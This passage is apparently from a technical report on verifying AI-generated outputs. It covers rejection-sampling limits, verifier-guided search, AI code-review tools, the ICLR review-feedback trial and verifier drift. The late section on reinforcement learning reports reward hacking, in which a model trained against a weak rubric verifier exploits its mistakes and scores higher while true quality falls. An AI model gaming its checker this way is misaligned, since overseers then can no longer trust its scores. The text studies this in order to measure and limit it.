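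The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact limits are unlikely to hold for current ones. Many of these hard problems would be easy for a stronger generator, but its users would probably give it harder work. People wrote the HumanEval tests, but a system in everyday use would often have to rely on tests written by a model. Such tests can also reject correct programs, and *SWE-Mutation* found that they often accept realistic wrong ones. Stroebl and colleagues expect model-written tests to make the problem worse but did not try them.

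Developers can use the same procedure to set a limit for their own system:

1. Draw 50 or more candidates for each held-out task, label them and record the verifier's verdicts.
2. Decide how much a wrong output costs compared with the value of a correct one.
3. For each possible limit, including zero, shuffle the candidates many times and calculate the mean payoff of returning the first accepted one.
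4. Choose the limit with the highest mean payoff.

The payoff curve is often flat near its peak. In the two-task example, the payoff is 0.28 with two draws and 0.29 with three, so a developer who pays for computing power might well stop at two.

### Raising the threshold

If the verifier gives scores, the system can also raise the threshold and accept fewer candidates, instead of drawing more at the same threshold. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) worked out in *ROC-n-reroll* how much this can help on a single task.

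The answer depends on the ROC curve, which plots t against f as the threshold moves. The strictest thresholds lie near the origin, where both rates approach 0. If the curve leaves the origin with slope s, then t is about s·f there. Putting this into the formula for accepted accuracy cancels f and leaves

limit = a·s / (a·s + 1 − a)

With a = 0.2 and s = 10, the limit on accuracy is 71%. At a strict threshold with f = 0.01 and t = 0.1, the system needs about 36 draws on average. Making the threshold ten times stricter raises that to about 357 draws, but accuracy stays at 71%. If the same verifier also has a looser threshold with t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, that threshold gives 69% accuracy with about four draws.

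The limit is 100% only if some correct candidates score higher than every wrong one. If 5% of correct candidates did, the system could accept only those and would need about 100 draws on average to find one.

Best-of-N approaches the same limit. As N grows, the selected candidate comes from the very top of the score range, so accuracy depends only on the share of candidates there that are correct. Dorner and colleagues also prove that rejection sampling is at least as accurate as best-of-N for the same average number of draws, provided that higher scores always mean better odds of being correct. Rejection sampling stops once it accepts a candidate, while best-of-N draws all N even if the first is excellent.

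Drawing more candidates can reduce accuracy, even on a single task, if a higher score doesn't always mean a candidate is more likely to be correct. Suppose 5% of candidates contain the same convincing but wrong argument, and the verifier scores it above everything else. Best-of-5 returns that argument 23% of the time, and best-of-50 returns it 92% of the time.

### Why a small trial doesn't reveal the limit

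It is tempting to try a verifier with two or three candidates and extend the curve. For best-of-2, accuracy is

a² + 2a(1 − a)·AUC

because the system succeeds if both candidates are correct, or if one is correct and the verifier ranks it first. The AUC for a task covers the whole score range, but the limit depends only on the top end.

For example, suppose verifier A gives a high score to 90% of correct candidates and 30% of wrong ones, while verifier B gives a high score to 65% and 5%. Both give every other candidate a low score, and the system breaks ties at random. Each has an AUC of 0.8. With a generator that is right 20% of the time, best-of-N gives these accuracies:

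| N | Verifier A | Verifier B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 30% | 30% |
| 5 | 40% | 50% |
| 10 | 43% | 66% |
| No limit | 43% | 76% |

A trial with two candidates can't show how accurate the system will be when it draws many more. Dorner and colleagues prove more generally that, without further knowledge of the verifier's ROC curve, good or bad results at low compute are compatible with an eventual accuracy anywhere from 0% to 100%. If a higher score always means a candidate is more likely to be correct, accuracy can't fall as the system draws more candidates, but it may stop improving immediately or keep rising to 100%.

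They tested the theory with Qwen3 and Llama models on GSM8K and MATH500. For a few individual questions, they sampled 1,000 answers, estimated each verifier's ROC curve and used it to predict accuracy. The predictions were close. On one question, several verifiers performed almost equally well up to best-of-3, then diverged. Across GSM8K, with Qwen3-1.7B as the generator, verifiers with 4 and 32 billion parameters performed the same with few candidates but noticeably differently with more.

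Estimating the slope directly takes many labelled mistakes. At a threshold where f is 1%, a suite with 200 wrong candidates would contain about two false acceptances. The 95% interval for f would then be about 0.3% to 3.6%. If t is 0.1 and a is 0.2, the limit could be from 41% to 90%. Developers who plan to use very strict thresholds or very large N should therefore test at those settings.

### When guided search falls behind

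A verifier that scores partial outputs can also discard a good solution before the generator has finished it. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) compared guided search with plain repeated sampling. The search kept b partial solutions. At each step, the generator wrote eight continuations of each, and the search kept the b that the verifier scored highest across all continuations.

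The team compared the pass@K of search and repeated sampling at the same number of finished solutions. The generators were two 7-billion-parameter models, and the verifiers estimated either the chance of reaching the right answer or the correctness of each step. With one finished solution, search using the step verifier led repeated sampling by more than 20 points on GSM8K. Repeated sampling was ahead by the time each method had finished 16 solutions, and it led by about five points at 32.

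On competition mathematics, the gap became much larger. The table shows search's lead over repeated sampling with the DeepSeekMath generator, in percentage points.

| MATH500 problems | Verifier | 1 solution | 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest level | Estimates chance of success | +11.6 | −3.1 |
| Hardest level | Estimates chance of success | +7.0 | −23.9 |
| Easiest level | Checks steps | +8.5 | −11.6 |
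| Hardest level | Checks steps | +2.5 | −37.8 |

When the team left the hardest level out of the training data, the first verifier's deficit on that level grew from 23.9 to 32.8 points. The comparison favored search, because search generated roughly eight times as much text for each finished solution.

A search can do better than independent attempts when few candidates are drawn but worse when many are. If a search has a 95% chance of keeping at least one good partial solution at each of ten steps, it still has one at the end only 60% of the time. A generator that is right on 10% of independent attempts finds a correct solution 57% of the time with eight attempts and 97% of the time with 32. A wider search also loses fewer good solutions, but in the team's experiments this wasn't enough to catch up with independent attempts.

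Yu and colleagues traced 77–89% of failed searches guided by the first verifier to steps where it discarded every partial solution that could still succeed. The remaining failures came from the generator. Choosing partial solutions partly at random, with higher-scoring ones more likely to survive, raised the rate at which selection steps kept a viable one by up to 11.8 points. Backtracking might also help.

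Repeated sampling produces more correct solutions for the hard problems, but these results don't show that it gives users better answers, because something still has to pick out the correct solutions. With an exact checker for finished solutions, such as Lean, the higher pass@K means more solved problems. With a learned verifier, some of the advantage may be lost in the final selection. Larger verifiers or more training data might reduce the losses, but the team did not test this.

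### The case for spending more on verification

Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal*, reach a much more favourable conclusion about verifiers. They compare two ways to prepare a model to use a budget of H tokens per problem. The first trains the model to imitate n worked solutions, which may include failed attempts and corrections. The second labels n of the model's own solutions as correct or wrong, trains a verifier on them, and uses the verifier for reinforcement learning or best-of-N.

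Their measure rewards both accuracy and speed by giving a model 1 point for every token left in the budget once it has found a correct solution. Compared with the best achievable model that stays reasonably close to the original, imitation can have a shortfall that grows as H/√n, while the verifier-based method's shortfall grows at most as H/n. If n grows in step with H, the verifier-based shortfall stays constant and the gap between the methods grows as √H. For example, when H and n are both 10,000, H/√n is 100 and H/n is 1, though the actual shortfalls also depend on constants left out here.

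The proof depends on two conditions. The original model's correct solutions must vary a lot in length, which makes them hard to imitate. The model must also have a reasonable chance of producing solutions that score well above its own average, so that there are better solutions for the verifier to select. Setlur and colleagues found that the Llama models they examined met both conditions.

In experiments on competition mathematics with models of 3 and 8 billion parameters, best-of-N needed about one-eighth as many tokens as imitation to reach the same accuracy. It led by 4.7 points on the problems with the most varied solutions but trailed by 2.1 points on those with the least varied.

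These findings are compatible with the ceiling because the comparisons differ. Setlur and colleagues compare training with and without a verifier, while Stroebl and colleagues compare a weak model that has a verifier with a single attempt by a stronger model. A verifier can be well worth using even if the weak model still performs worse than the stronger one.

The assumptions about the verifier also differ. Stroebl and colleagues assume fixed tests, and Dorner and colleagues assume a fixed ROC curve. In Setlur and colleagues' theory, the verifier gets more training labels as the token budget grows, and the test problems come from the same source as the training problems. They score a wrong answer 0, the same as no answer, so their measure leaves out the harm that made a fourth draw a bad choice in the two-task example.

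In one of their own experiments, on an artificial task with a fixed amount of training data and no new labels, the model trained against a verifier nearly matched the expert until the token budget became very large, then fell slightly behind. The team thinks the verifier had become less accurate on the longer outputs and the model had learned to exploit its mistakes. If a system's outputs are already close to the ceiling, labelling more mistakes and retraining the verifier will probably help more than raising the limit on draws.

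## Turning the verifier's findings into feedback for users

Users have to spend time working out whether a finding is true and what to do about it, so developers of a feedback tool must decide which findings are worth showing and what each should contain. Most of the evidence comes from code review, in which programmers examine a proposed change before it joins the main code.

### What a useful finding contains

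The fifth median function passed both tests but sorted the caller's list. A useful finding about it might read:

> On line 2, `numbers.sort()` reorders the caller's list. If `x` is `[3, 1, 2]`, calling `median(x)` changes it to `[1, 2, 3]`. Using `sorted(numbers)` instead would leave `x` unchanged.

The message gives a location, a claim and evidence, and the programmer can reproduce the problem with one call. A warning that "this function may have side effects" would be just as true, but the programmer would have to repeat the verifier's work to find out what it meant.

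A finding doesn't have to include a suggested replacement, but findings that include one are more often useful. Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, studied 54,713 review comments that three AI tools (Copilot, Cursor and OpenAI's Codex) left on 341 Python projects on GitHub. They counted a comment as useful if a person marked the thread as resolved or wrote that they had fixed the problem. By this measure, 75.5% of comments with ready-made replacement code were useful, compared with 64.6% of those without. The difference remained after they controlled for the comment's length, clarity and type of explanation.

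But the replacement code may not be what leads developers to act on a comment. Problems with a one-line fix are often simpler, and a developer can accept a suggestion on GitHub with a click and little thought. The team's statistical model was also poor at predicting which comments developers would act on, with an AUC of 0.58. Among comments about functional faults, those that developers left alone had a median length of 634 characters, compared with 480 for those they acted on. Developers acted slightly more often on comments that cited a rule or an example than on those that described a hypothetical scenario.

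Cynthia and colleagues also read 470 discussions under unresolved comments. In 112 of them, the developer said the code was written that way on purpose, and in 67 the comment was wrong. In another 12, the code already dealt with the problem, in one case four lines above the commented line. A verifier could avoid some of these mistakes by reading the surrounding code and the project's written conventions before reporting anything. But experienced contributors wrote 81 of the 112 replies defending a deliberate choice, so the missing information was often something only they knew.

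### When to show a finding

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, give the rule that OpenAI's code-review team follows. A finding is worth showing if the expected saving exceeds the cost of checking it plus the expected cost of a false alarm. If q is the probability that the finding is correct, S the saving if it is, C the cost of checking it and F the further cost of a false alarm, the condition is

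q·S > C + (1 − q)·F

which rearranges to

q > (C + F) / (S + F)

OpenAI doesn't publish values for these costs. Suppose a finding takes 5 minutes to check and a false alarm wastes another 10. If catching a bug now saves 60 minutes later, the threshold is 15/70, so the tool should show the finding if it is more than 21% likely to be correct. For a style point that saves 6 minutes, the threshold is 15/16, or 94%. If each finding has a 50% chance of being correct, showing the bug saves an average of 20 minutes, while showing the style point loses an average of 7.

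Better evidence lowers the threshold because it makes a finding quicker to check. In the table, a false alarm always wastes 10 minutes.

| Saving if the finding is correct | Time to check it | Show it if the probability is above |
|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 5 minutes | 21% |
| 60 minutes | 1 minute | 16% |
| 6 minutes | 5 minutes | 94% |
| 6 minutes | 1 minute | 69% |
| 4 minutes | 5 minutes | Never |
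| 60 minutes | 60 minutes | Never |

The last row is realistic. In her talk *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (2025), Trębacz describes comments on her own old code that she first thought were wrong. She needed an hour of digging to discover that the reviewer was right. An input that triggers the bug might have reduced that hour to a minute.

The rule needs calibrated probabilities, since an overconfident verifier will show findings whose true probability is below the threshold. The rule can also go wrong when the possible saving is very large. If catching a security hole would save 1,000 minutes, the threshold is only 1.5%. At that level, developers would read about 66 false alarms for each real hole, and few would keep reading. In interviews for *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), a developer described being flooded with false positives, then ignoring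 the feedback and missing real issues. Each false alarm therefore does more harm when there have been many others, which a fixed F doesn't account for. A team can allow for this by also setting a minimum precision for findings, whatever the possible saving.

### When to stay silent

Some true findings aren't worth reporting either. Roy Choudhary, Mahajan and Bond (2025), in *uReview*, describe how Uber's review tool decides what to leave out:

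1. It skips configuration files, generated code and experimental directories.
2. Language models with separate prompts look for bugs, breaches of Uber's coding conventions and security problems.
3. Another prompt gives each comment a confidence score, and the tool drops those below a threshold. The threshold depends on the prompt that produced the comment, the programming language and the kind of problem.
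4. The tool merges comments that make the same point.
5. It drops whole categories that developers have rarely found valuable.

Uber's engineers gave poor ratings to comments on readability, style, minor logging changes and small speed gains. They preferred reports of bugs and missing error handling, especially with an example or a link to internal documentation. Every comment has "Useful" and "Not Useful" buttons, and the team uses the ratings to adjust the thresholds. The team leaves simple style rules to conventional static analysis, which checks them more cheaply and reliably.

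Uber says that when engineers rate a comment, they mark it as useful 75% of the time. This figure leaves out engineers who don't rate comments, including any who have stopped reading them. It also doesn't measure how many comments about real bugs the filters removed. To find out, the team would need to check a random sample of the suppressed comments.

### OpenAI's code reviewer

Most earlier tools gave the model only the changed lines and perhaps a little surrounding code. This is fast, but it often isn't enough to judge a change. For example, sorting a list in place is harmless if no caller uses the original order afterwards, but checking that requires the rest of the code base.

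Trębacz and colleagues gave GPT-5 access to the whole repository and let it run code. It caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms than when given only the changed lines. Further training for code review improved it again. The team traded some recall for higher precision because developers bypass a noisy tool. Users can adjust this balance with written instructions, from reporting only serious faults it is sure of to reporting as many as possible. OpenAI keeps this reviewer separate from the checks it uses to train generators, where missing a mistake matters more than a false alarm.

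By October 2025 the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 external pull requests (proposed code changes) a day, as well as every pull request inside OpenAI. Authors changed their code after 52.7% of its comments, and more than 80% of the reactions to comments were positive. The reviewer commented on 36% of pull requests written entirely by Codex in the cloud, and 46% of those comments led to a code change, compared with 53% of comments on pull requests written by people.

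The gap between 46% and 53% could mean that the reviewer raises more false alarms on model-written code, that people care less about code they didn't write, or that the problems in model-written code are smaller. OpenAI considers the reviewer similarly effective on model-written and human-written code. But the generator and the reviewer are the same underlying model, so they may have the same blind spots, and the share of comments acted on doesn't account for bugs that both missed.

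A separate test gives some evidence about missed bugs. The team collected problems that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed, then varied how much computing power the new reviewer could use. Even with little computing power, the new reviewer found a large share of the serious problems, and adding more mainly reduced false alarms. It found a larger share of the known problems in human-written code than in model-written code, and the share it found in model-written code fell faster as computing power decreased. The test can't measure how often the new reviewer finds bugs that the earlier one missed.

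All these figures come from OpenAI, which doesn't say how many comments they cover or how it decided that a code change was a response to a comment.

### Why a changed line doesn't prove a real bug

An author may change a line even if the comment didn't identify a real bug, whether to end a discussion, to suit a style preference, or because a coding agent applies every suggestion automatically. OpenAI notes that Codex often helped authors make the changes. A developer can also agree that a bug is real but leave it for later. In 114 of the 470 unresolved discussions that Cynthia and colleagues read, the developer had accepted the comment.

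Adopted suggestions can even make code worse. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) compared code suggestions from AI agents and people in 278,790 review conversations. Projects adopted 16.6% of the agents' suggestions and 56.5% of the human ones. The agents' adopted suggestions were associated with larger increases in code size and complexity than the human ones. Some of that increase may be useful, such as added error handling, but the fact that a suggestion was adopted doesn't show whether it improved the code.

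The published rates also measure different things. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) paired 31,073 comments by CodeRabbit, a commercial tool, with developers' responses, and found that developers rejected more than half. Uber reruns its own tool five times on the final code and counts a comment as addressed if the tool no longer makes it. This saves labour, but it also counts a comment as addressed when a change merely hides the bug from the tool.

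| Reviewer | Source | What counts as success | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | Cynthia and colleagues | A person marks the thread as resolved | 72.9% |
| uReview | Roy Choudhary and colleagues | The tool no longer reports the problem | 65% |
| Codex | Cynthia and colleagues | A person marks the thread as resolved | 54.8% |
| OpenAI's reviewer | Trębacz and colleagues | The author changes the code | 52.7% |
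| CodeRabbit | *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* | The developer's response accepts the comment | 36.4% |
| Various AI agents | *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* | The suggested code enters the code base | 16.6% |

The independent figure for Codex is close to OpenAI's, which is mildly reassuring, although a thread can be marked as resolved without a change to the code. The table can't be used to rank the tools, because they comment on different kinds of issues and a tool can raise its rate by reporting easy ones. Copilot comments a lot on documentation and coding approach, while 88.6% of the resolved Codex comments concern functional defects.

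Precision, the share of findings that are correct, is a more direct measure but hard to obtain. OpenAI hired experienced engineers to judge whether comments were correct, and Trębacz says the engineers found this very hard with code they didn't maintain. The people who own the code are probably better judges, if they can spare the time.

### The randomised trial at ICLR 2025

None of these deployments has a randomised control group, so they can't show what developers would have changed anyway. The best evidence on that question comes from academic peer review. ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, tested a tool that gave reviewers feedback on their own reviews, and *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports the results.

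The organisers randomly divided the submitted papers into three equal groups. They selected all the reviews of papers in one group for feedback, half the reviews in another and none in the last. In total they selected 22,467 reviews and left 22,364 as controls. The tool posted its suggestions an hour after a reviewer submitted a selected review. Only the reviewer and the conference's programme chairs could see the suggestions, and the reviewer could ignore them.

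The tool looked for vague criticisms, questions that the paper already answered and unprofessional remarks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, did the work in several stages:

1. Two copies of the model read the paper and the review, and each wrote suggestions.
2. Another call merged the two lists.
3. A critic prompt checked the suggestions against the paper and removed wrong or petty ones.
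4. A last prompt put the list into a standard format.
5. Four automated tests decided whether to post it. If it failed, the tool started again, and after a second failure it posted nothing.

The tests blocked feedback for 829 reviews, and another 2,692 needed none. That left 18,946 reviews that received feedback, slightly fewer than the "more than 20,000" in the paper's summary. Processing each review took about a minute and cost about 50 cents.

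Thakkar and colleagues' reliability tests checked that the feedback offered a suggestion rather than only praise, addressed the reviewer rather than the paper's author, added something to the reviewer's comment, and was correctly formatted. They didn't check whether the feedback was true. The only safeguard for accuracy was the critic prompt, which came from the same model that wrote the feedback. To limit invented claims, the instructions allowed the tool to say that a paper already answered a question only if the tool was certain and could quote the passage, so it rarely made such comments.

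One of these rare comments shows how pointing to a precise location helps. A reviewer asked, "How is the performance on Llama?" The tool pointed to the table with results for Llama 2, and the reviewer revised the question to ask about Llama 3 on a particular dataset.

Of the reviewers who received feedback, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% of the controls. This comparison leaves out the 3,521 reviews that were selected for feedback but got none. Even if none of those were revised, the rate for all selected reviews would be 22.4%, so selection for feedback raised the rate by at least 13 percentage points.

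The evidence that the reviews got better is weaker. Being selected for feedback made reviews 14 words longer on average. The 80-word increase that the paper highlights applies only to reviewers who chose to revise. Two AI researchers compared 100 revised reviews with the originals without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. But the team had picked these 100 from reviews where the reviewer adopted more than 60% of the suggestions, so they represent successful cases. The two researchers may also have favoured longer text, a bias that Thakkar and colleagues cite from earlier research on judging reviews.

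Reviewers adopted 12,222 of the 69,836 suggestions, according to a language model that compared versions of the reviews. Some reviewers copied suggestions word for word. In one case, the tool proposed two questions about applying a method to other visual tasks, and the reviewer pasted both into the review. The comment became more specific, but it may not reflect any further thought about the paper.

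Feedback also had small effects on the discussion that followed. Authors' replies were 6% longer if the reviewer had been selected for feedback, and reviewers' answers to those replies were 5.5% longer. The acceptance rate was 32.3% for papers with at least one selected review and 30.8% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

*What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) surveyed and interviewed reviewers from the same conference. The reviewers found the feedback relevant but doubted its substance. They welcomed help with clarity and resisted suggestions that challenged their judgement of the paper. Users would probably resist feedback that a proof is wrong more than a request for a clearer sentence, so the trial's revision rate may not carry over to findings about correctness.

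### Meta's RADAR

People can also use a verifier to decide which outputs they don't need to read. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that approves some code changes without human review. Meta built it because AI tools had increased the amount of code faster than people could review it. Over a year, the number of changes per developer rose by 51%, and the average size of a human-submitted change roughly doubled.

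A change normally has to pass several checks:

1. Fixed rules exclude sensitive code, such as code subject to financial regulation, and authors or automated sources without an established record.
2. A trained model estimates the risk that the change will cause a production incident. For changes written by people, only the safest 5% qualify by default. For trusted automated sources, the safest 50% do.
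3. A language model reads the code. It must place every part of the change in a safe category, such as removing unused code or adding tests, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. A single sign of risk sends the change to a person.
4. The usual automated builds and tests must be in an acceptable state.

Some human-written changes can go live immediately and receive a human review afterwards, while those that meet stricter criteria need no review. Approved changes from automated sources go live after a delay, during which a person can reject them. An automated source that has caused an incident in the past 60 days doesn't qualify.

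RADAR reviewed 535,290 changes, put 331,720 of them into the code base, and reached 25,000 reviews a day. Meta reports that developers reversed RADAR-reviewed changes a third as often as other changes, and that these changes caused production incidents one-fiftieth as often.

These ratios suggest that Meta can identify a large group of low-risk changes and spare people from reading them without an obvious rise in incidents. They don't show that RADAR reviews code better than people do, because the system accepts only changes that already look safe, and removing unused code would cause few incidents whoever reviewed it. To separate the effect of the reviewer from the effect of this selection, Meta would have to assign eligible changes at random to RADAR or to a human reviewer. The rates also count all the changes RADAR reviewed, including the 38% it didn't put into the code base itself.

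The paper also reports that RADAR cut the median time to complete a change by "over 330%". No duration can fall by more than 100%, so the figure may mean that human-reviewed changes took more than three or four times as long. The reported 35% fall in median review time is more plausible.

Automated review hasn't removed the bottleneck everywhere. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed 2,590 people at another large software company. Those who used AI review didn't report less difficulty keeping up with the number of pull requests. Busier teams may adopt such tools sooner, which could hide a benefit. But RADAR saves time by skipping human review, whereas most tools only add comments to it.

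### What people infer from a clean report

When a reviewer tool finds nothing, many people take that as approval. A survey respondent in *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) worried that colleagues would think "if any other issue exists, the bot would have written it". Trębacz says OpenAI has started to see people assume that code is safe to deploy once the reviewer has given it a thumbs-up. OpenAI calls over-reliance a serious risk. It also reports, without figures, that fewer merged changes now need a later bug fix.

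Suppose that 100 of 1,000 changes contain one serious bug each, and that a human reviewer catches half of them. A tool with a finding recall of 60% reports 60 of the bugs, and the developers fix them. If the reviewer checks the other changes as carefully as before and catches half of the remaining 40 bugs, 20 get through. If the reviewer trusts every clean report and stops looking, all 40 get through, only 10 fewer than without the tool. With a recall of 40%, a reviewer who trusted the tool this way would let 60 through, 10 more than without it.

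Repeating the check doesn't always reveal that a clean report is wrong. In a small experiment in *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), a model reviewed a function with a planted error in its method of interpolation. In all five reviews, the model questioned whether the input was sorted, missed the planted error and declared the function correct. A reader might trust that verdict more because of the sensible remark about sorting. In another set of functions, Claude found every planted bug in every run, but those were textbook mistakes such as an off-by-one error. Finding the interpolation error required knowing what the function was for. A clean report is therefore better evidence against common programming mistakes than against a misunderstanding of the task.

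Findings can also draw attention away from what the tool missed. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) summarises a controlled study in which expert developers reviewed code using AI-written reviews. The developers focused on the code the AI reviews flagged. They found more low-severity problems but not more high-severity ones, and they didn't save time or feel more confident.

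A clean report should say what the tool checked and what it left out. The automated tester that Wang and Smith, in *The Verification Stack*, describe for OpenHands is a useful model. It runs the changed software as a user would, posts the commands, outputs and screenshots, and lists what it couldn't verify. For the fifth median function, a clean report after the original two tests could read:

> The function returned the expected median for `[3, 1, 2]` and `[4, 1, 3, 2]`. The tool did not test empty lists or check whether the function changes its input. In past tests on this project, the tool reported 60% of known serious bugs.

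This would point the programmer to the exact place where the function is wrong, whereas a green tick or "Looks good" would suggest that nothing was left to check. The 60% should come from the team's own evaluation suite, and it will usually be somewhat too high because nobody has found all the bugs.

There seems to be no controlled test of whether such wording makes people review more carefully, and they may learn to skip it like other standard text. A team could find out by planting harmless test bugs that the tool is known to miss, then randomly showing each reviewer a plain approval, the longer report or nothing. If reviewers who see either report catch fewer planted bugs than those who see nothing, the team should hide clean reports until the human review is finished.

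## Keeping the verifier reliable as the generator changes

The 60% recall in that sample report would describe one verifier checking one generator's code. Rates measured on an evaluation suite can go out of date even if nobody changes the verifier. A new generator may make different errors, the generator and verifier may share a mistake that the suite doesn't contain, or developers may train the generator on the verifier's verdicts.

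### When a new generator makes different errors

In the earlier example with a = 0.3, t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, accepted accuracy was 79%. Suppose the team switches to a generator that is right 60% of the time. If t and f stayed the same, accepted accuracy would rise to 93%. But verifiers tend to catch a smaller share of a stronger generator's errors, as Zhou and colleagues found. If f rises to 0.4, accepted accuracy is 77%, slightly lower than before, although the generator is twice as accurate.

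Changing the generator can even make selection worse than chance. Wang and colleagues trained one version of the OpenHands critic on code survival alone, without the 24 behavioural features. It chose among four attempts by the same model on SWE-bench tasks where some attempts succeeded and others failed. It beat random choice by 7.0 points with Claude Sonnet 4.5 but fell 8.1 points below it with Claude Opus 4.5. Both models come from Anthropic, so staying with one developer offers little protection. The version that also learned the behavioural features did slightly better than random choice with both models. Wang and colleagues think these features describe failures that look much the same across models.

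More training data may also help. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained verifiers for coding agents and found that some trained on fewer than 5,000 attempts chose worse as the number of candidates grew. They suspect that a larger pool is more likely to contain an unfamiliar kind of attempt that the verifier overrates. Verifiers trained on more than 20,000 attempts generally chose better from larger pools. The experiment varied the amount of data, not the generator, so it is only indirect evidence about changing the generator.

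### Models checking their own answers

The obvious way to get a verifier is to ask the generator to check its own work. Lu and colleagues compared this with verification by other models, using verifier gain, which is the accuracy of the answers the verifier accepts minus the generator's own accuracy. They also ran rejection sampling with 144 generator-verifier pairs. Verifier gain predicted the actual improvement well, and better with up to ten draws than with three.

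Across the 37 models in the study, gains were smallest when a model judged its own answers and largest when it judged answers from other model families. Models that were better at solving problems accepted more wrong answers from themselves and their own family, but slightly fewer from other families. Training models to reason also made them better at checking other families' answers but more likely to accept their own mistakes.

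Part of this is probably because the verifier and generator reason in similar ways. Lu and colleagues compared the text of different models' solutions and found that verifiers accepted more wrong answers from generators whose solutions resembled their own. Some models also check their work while solving a problem. Qwen3 and DeepSeek models did so in 96% and 73% of their answers, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. A model that misses a mistake on its first check will often miss it again on a second.

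The comparison probably overstates the benefit of using another family, because the groups contained different generators. Many of the generators outside a strong model's family were weaker, which left more room for improvement and may have made their mistakes easier to spot. A developer usually has a fixed generator and should compare the available verifiers on that generator's outputs.

A verifier from another company can also share the generator's mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models were both wrong, they often gave the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models did so more often. A model from Google and one from Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Choosing a verifier from another model family is a sensible starting point, but developers still have to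 measure how many of the generator's mistakes it accepts.

### Tests written under a false premise

A generator and verifier can also share a mistake because both get it from the same prompt. If someone requesting the median function wrongly said the list was already sorted, a function that took the middle element without sorting would pass every test on a sorted list of odd length.

In *Verification Trap*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) added one false sentence of this kind to programming tasks and left the hidden tests unchanged. A model wrote 64 programs from the altered description, and a verifier wrote tests from the same description. The system returned the program that passed the largest share of those tests. In one task, the selected program assumed that every number after the first even one was also even. None of the verifier's tests contained a list that exposed this mistake, so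 the system chose it over a correct program among the 64.

With the false sentence, the share of tasks for which the system returned a correct program fell by an average of 8.4 percentage points across eleven combinations of model and benchmark. About half of this drop came from tasks where none of the 64 programs was correct, and the rest came from tasks where the system picked a wrong program even though a correct one existed.

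The tests show how this happened. With the original descriptions, 41% of the list tests written by a 32-billion-parameter model used an unsorted list. Adding the false claim that inputs were sorted cut this to 22%, while with a true but irrelevant sentence it was 42%. Writing more tests barely helped. When a smaller model wrote 30 tests instead of five, the system passed over correct programs just as often on HumanEval+ and only 2.6 points less often on MBPP, another set of short Python tasks. The additional tests came from the same description and missed much the same cases.

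Changing the source of the evidence worked better. He and colleagues kept the same programs but removed the false sentence from the verifier's prompt, and the rate of avoidable wrong selections fell by 2.9 to 7.9 points, depending on the verifier. In another comparison, extra tests raised the share of correct selections from 77.0% to 78.0%, while a separate check for fragile assumptions, which didn't rely on the false premise, raised it to as much as 82.4%. Perfect selection would have reached 89.9%. These percentages are consistent with about 148 tasks, so the separate check added roughly eight correct selections.

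The team planted every false sentence, so the study doesn't show how often real requests contain one. A programmer who writes that a list is sorted may mean it, and then the shortcut is correct. The models were small or are now old, but avoidable wrong selections increased at every size from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The safest response is to write tests from an independent description of the task, such as the project's documentation, and to ask the user when that description and the request disagree.

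### Training the generator on the verifier's verdicts

In reinforcement learning, the generator writes several candidates, the verifier scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. If the verifier accepts one kind of wrong output, training makes that kind more common too. Suppose the verifier rejects every wrong candidate except those of one kind, which make up 2% of all wrong candidates, so f is 0.02. If training raises that share to 40%, f rises to 0.4 although the verifier hasn't changed. Measuring f on the old evaluation suite would still give 0.02, because its candidates date from before the training.

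In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer medical and scientific questions. One language model, the verifier, scored the answers against written criteria and supplied the reward. A panel of three stronger models from different developers judged the same answers, but training did not use its verdicts. With a weak verifier, the training score kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. On a separate medical benchmark, the model improved at first and later lost a quarter of that improvement.

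A stronger verifier kept the two scores close together, though the panel still rejected some of the newly credited work. The stronger verifier also couldn't correct for what the criteria left out. When strong models judged overall quality without the criteria, they preferred the answers from before training. The judges were language models, so their verdicts are also only estimates of true quality.

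### How DeepSeekMath-V2 trained a verifier alongside the generator

One response is to retrain the verifier as the generator improves. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, describe how the Chinese company DeepSeek did this for proofs in ordinary prose:

1. **Train a proof verifier.** Experts gave model-written proofs a score of 1 if they were complete, 0.5 if they had minor errors or gaps, and 0 if they had a fatal flaw. The verifier learned to list a proof's problems and predict this score.
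2. **Check the verifier's criticisms.** A verifier could earn full reward for scoring a flawed proof correctly while inventing the flaw. Experts therefore graded its criticisms too, and the team trained a second model to judge whether they were real and justified the score. The verifier's reward then depended on both the score and the criticisms.
3. **Train the generator.** For each problem, the generator wrote a proof and an assessment of its own proof. The verifier scored the proof, and the second check graded the assessment.
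4. **Label new proofs.** The team used many verifier runs to label the improved generator's proofs, retrained the verifier on them and repeated the cycle.

If s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ the generator's own score and m the grade for its assessment, the generator's reward for a correctly formatted answer was

reward = 0.76·s + 0.24·(1 − |s′ − s|)·m

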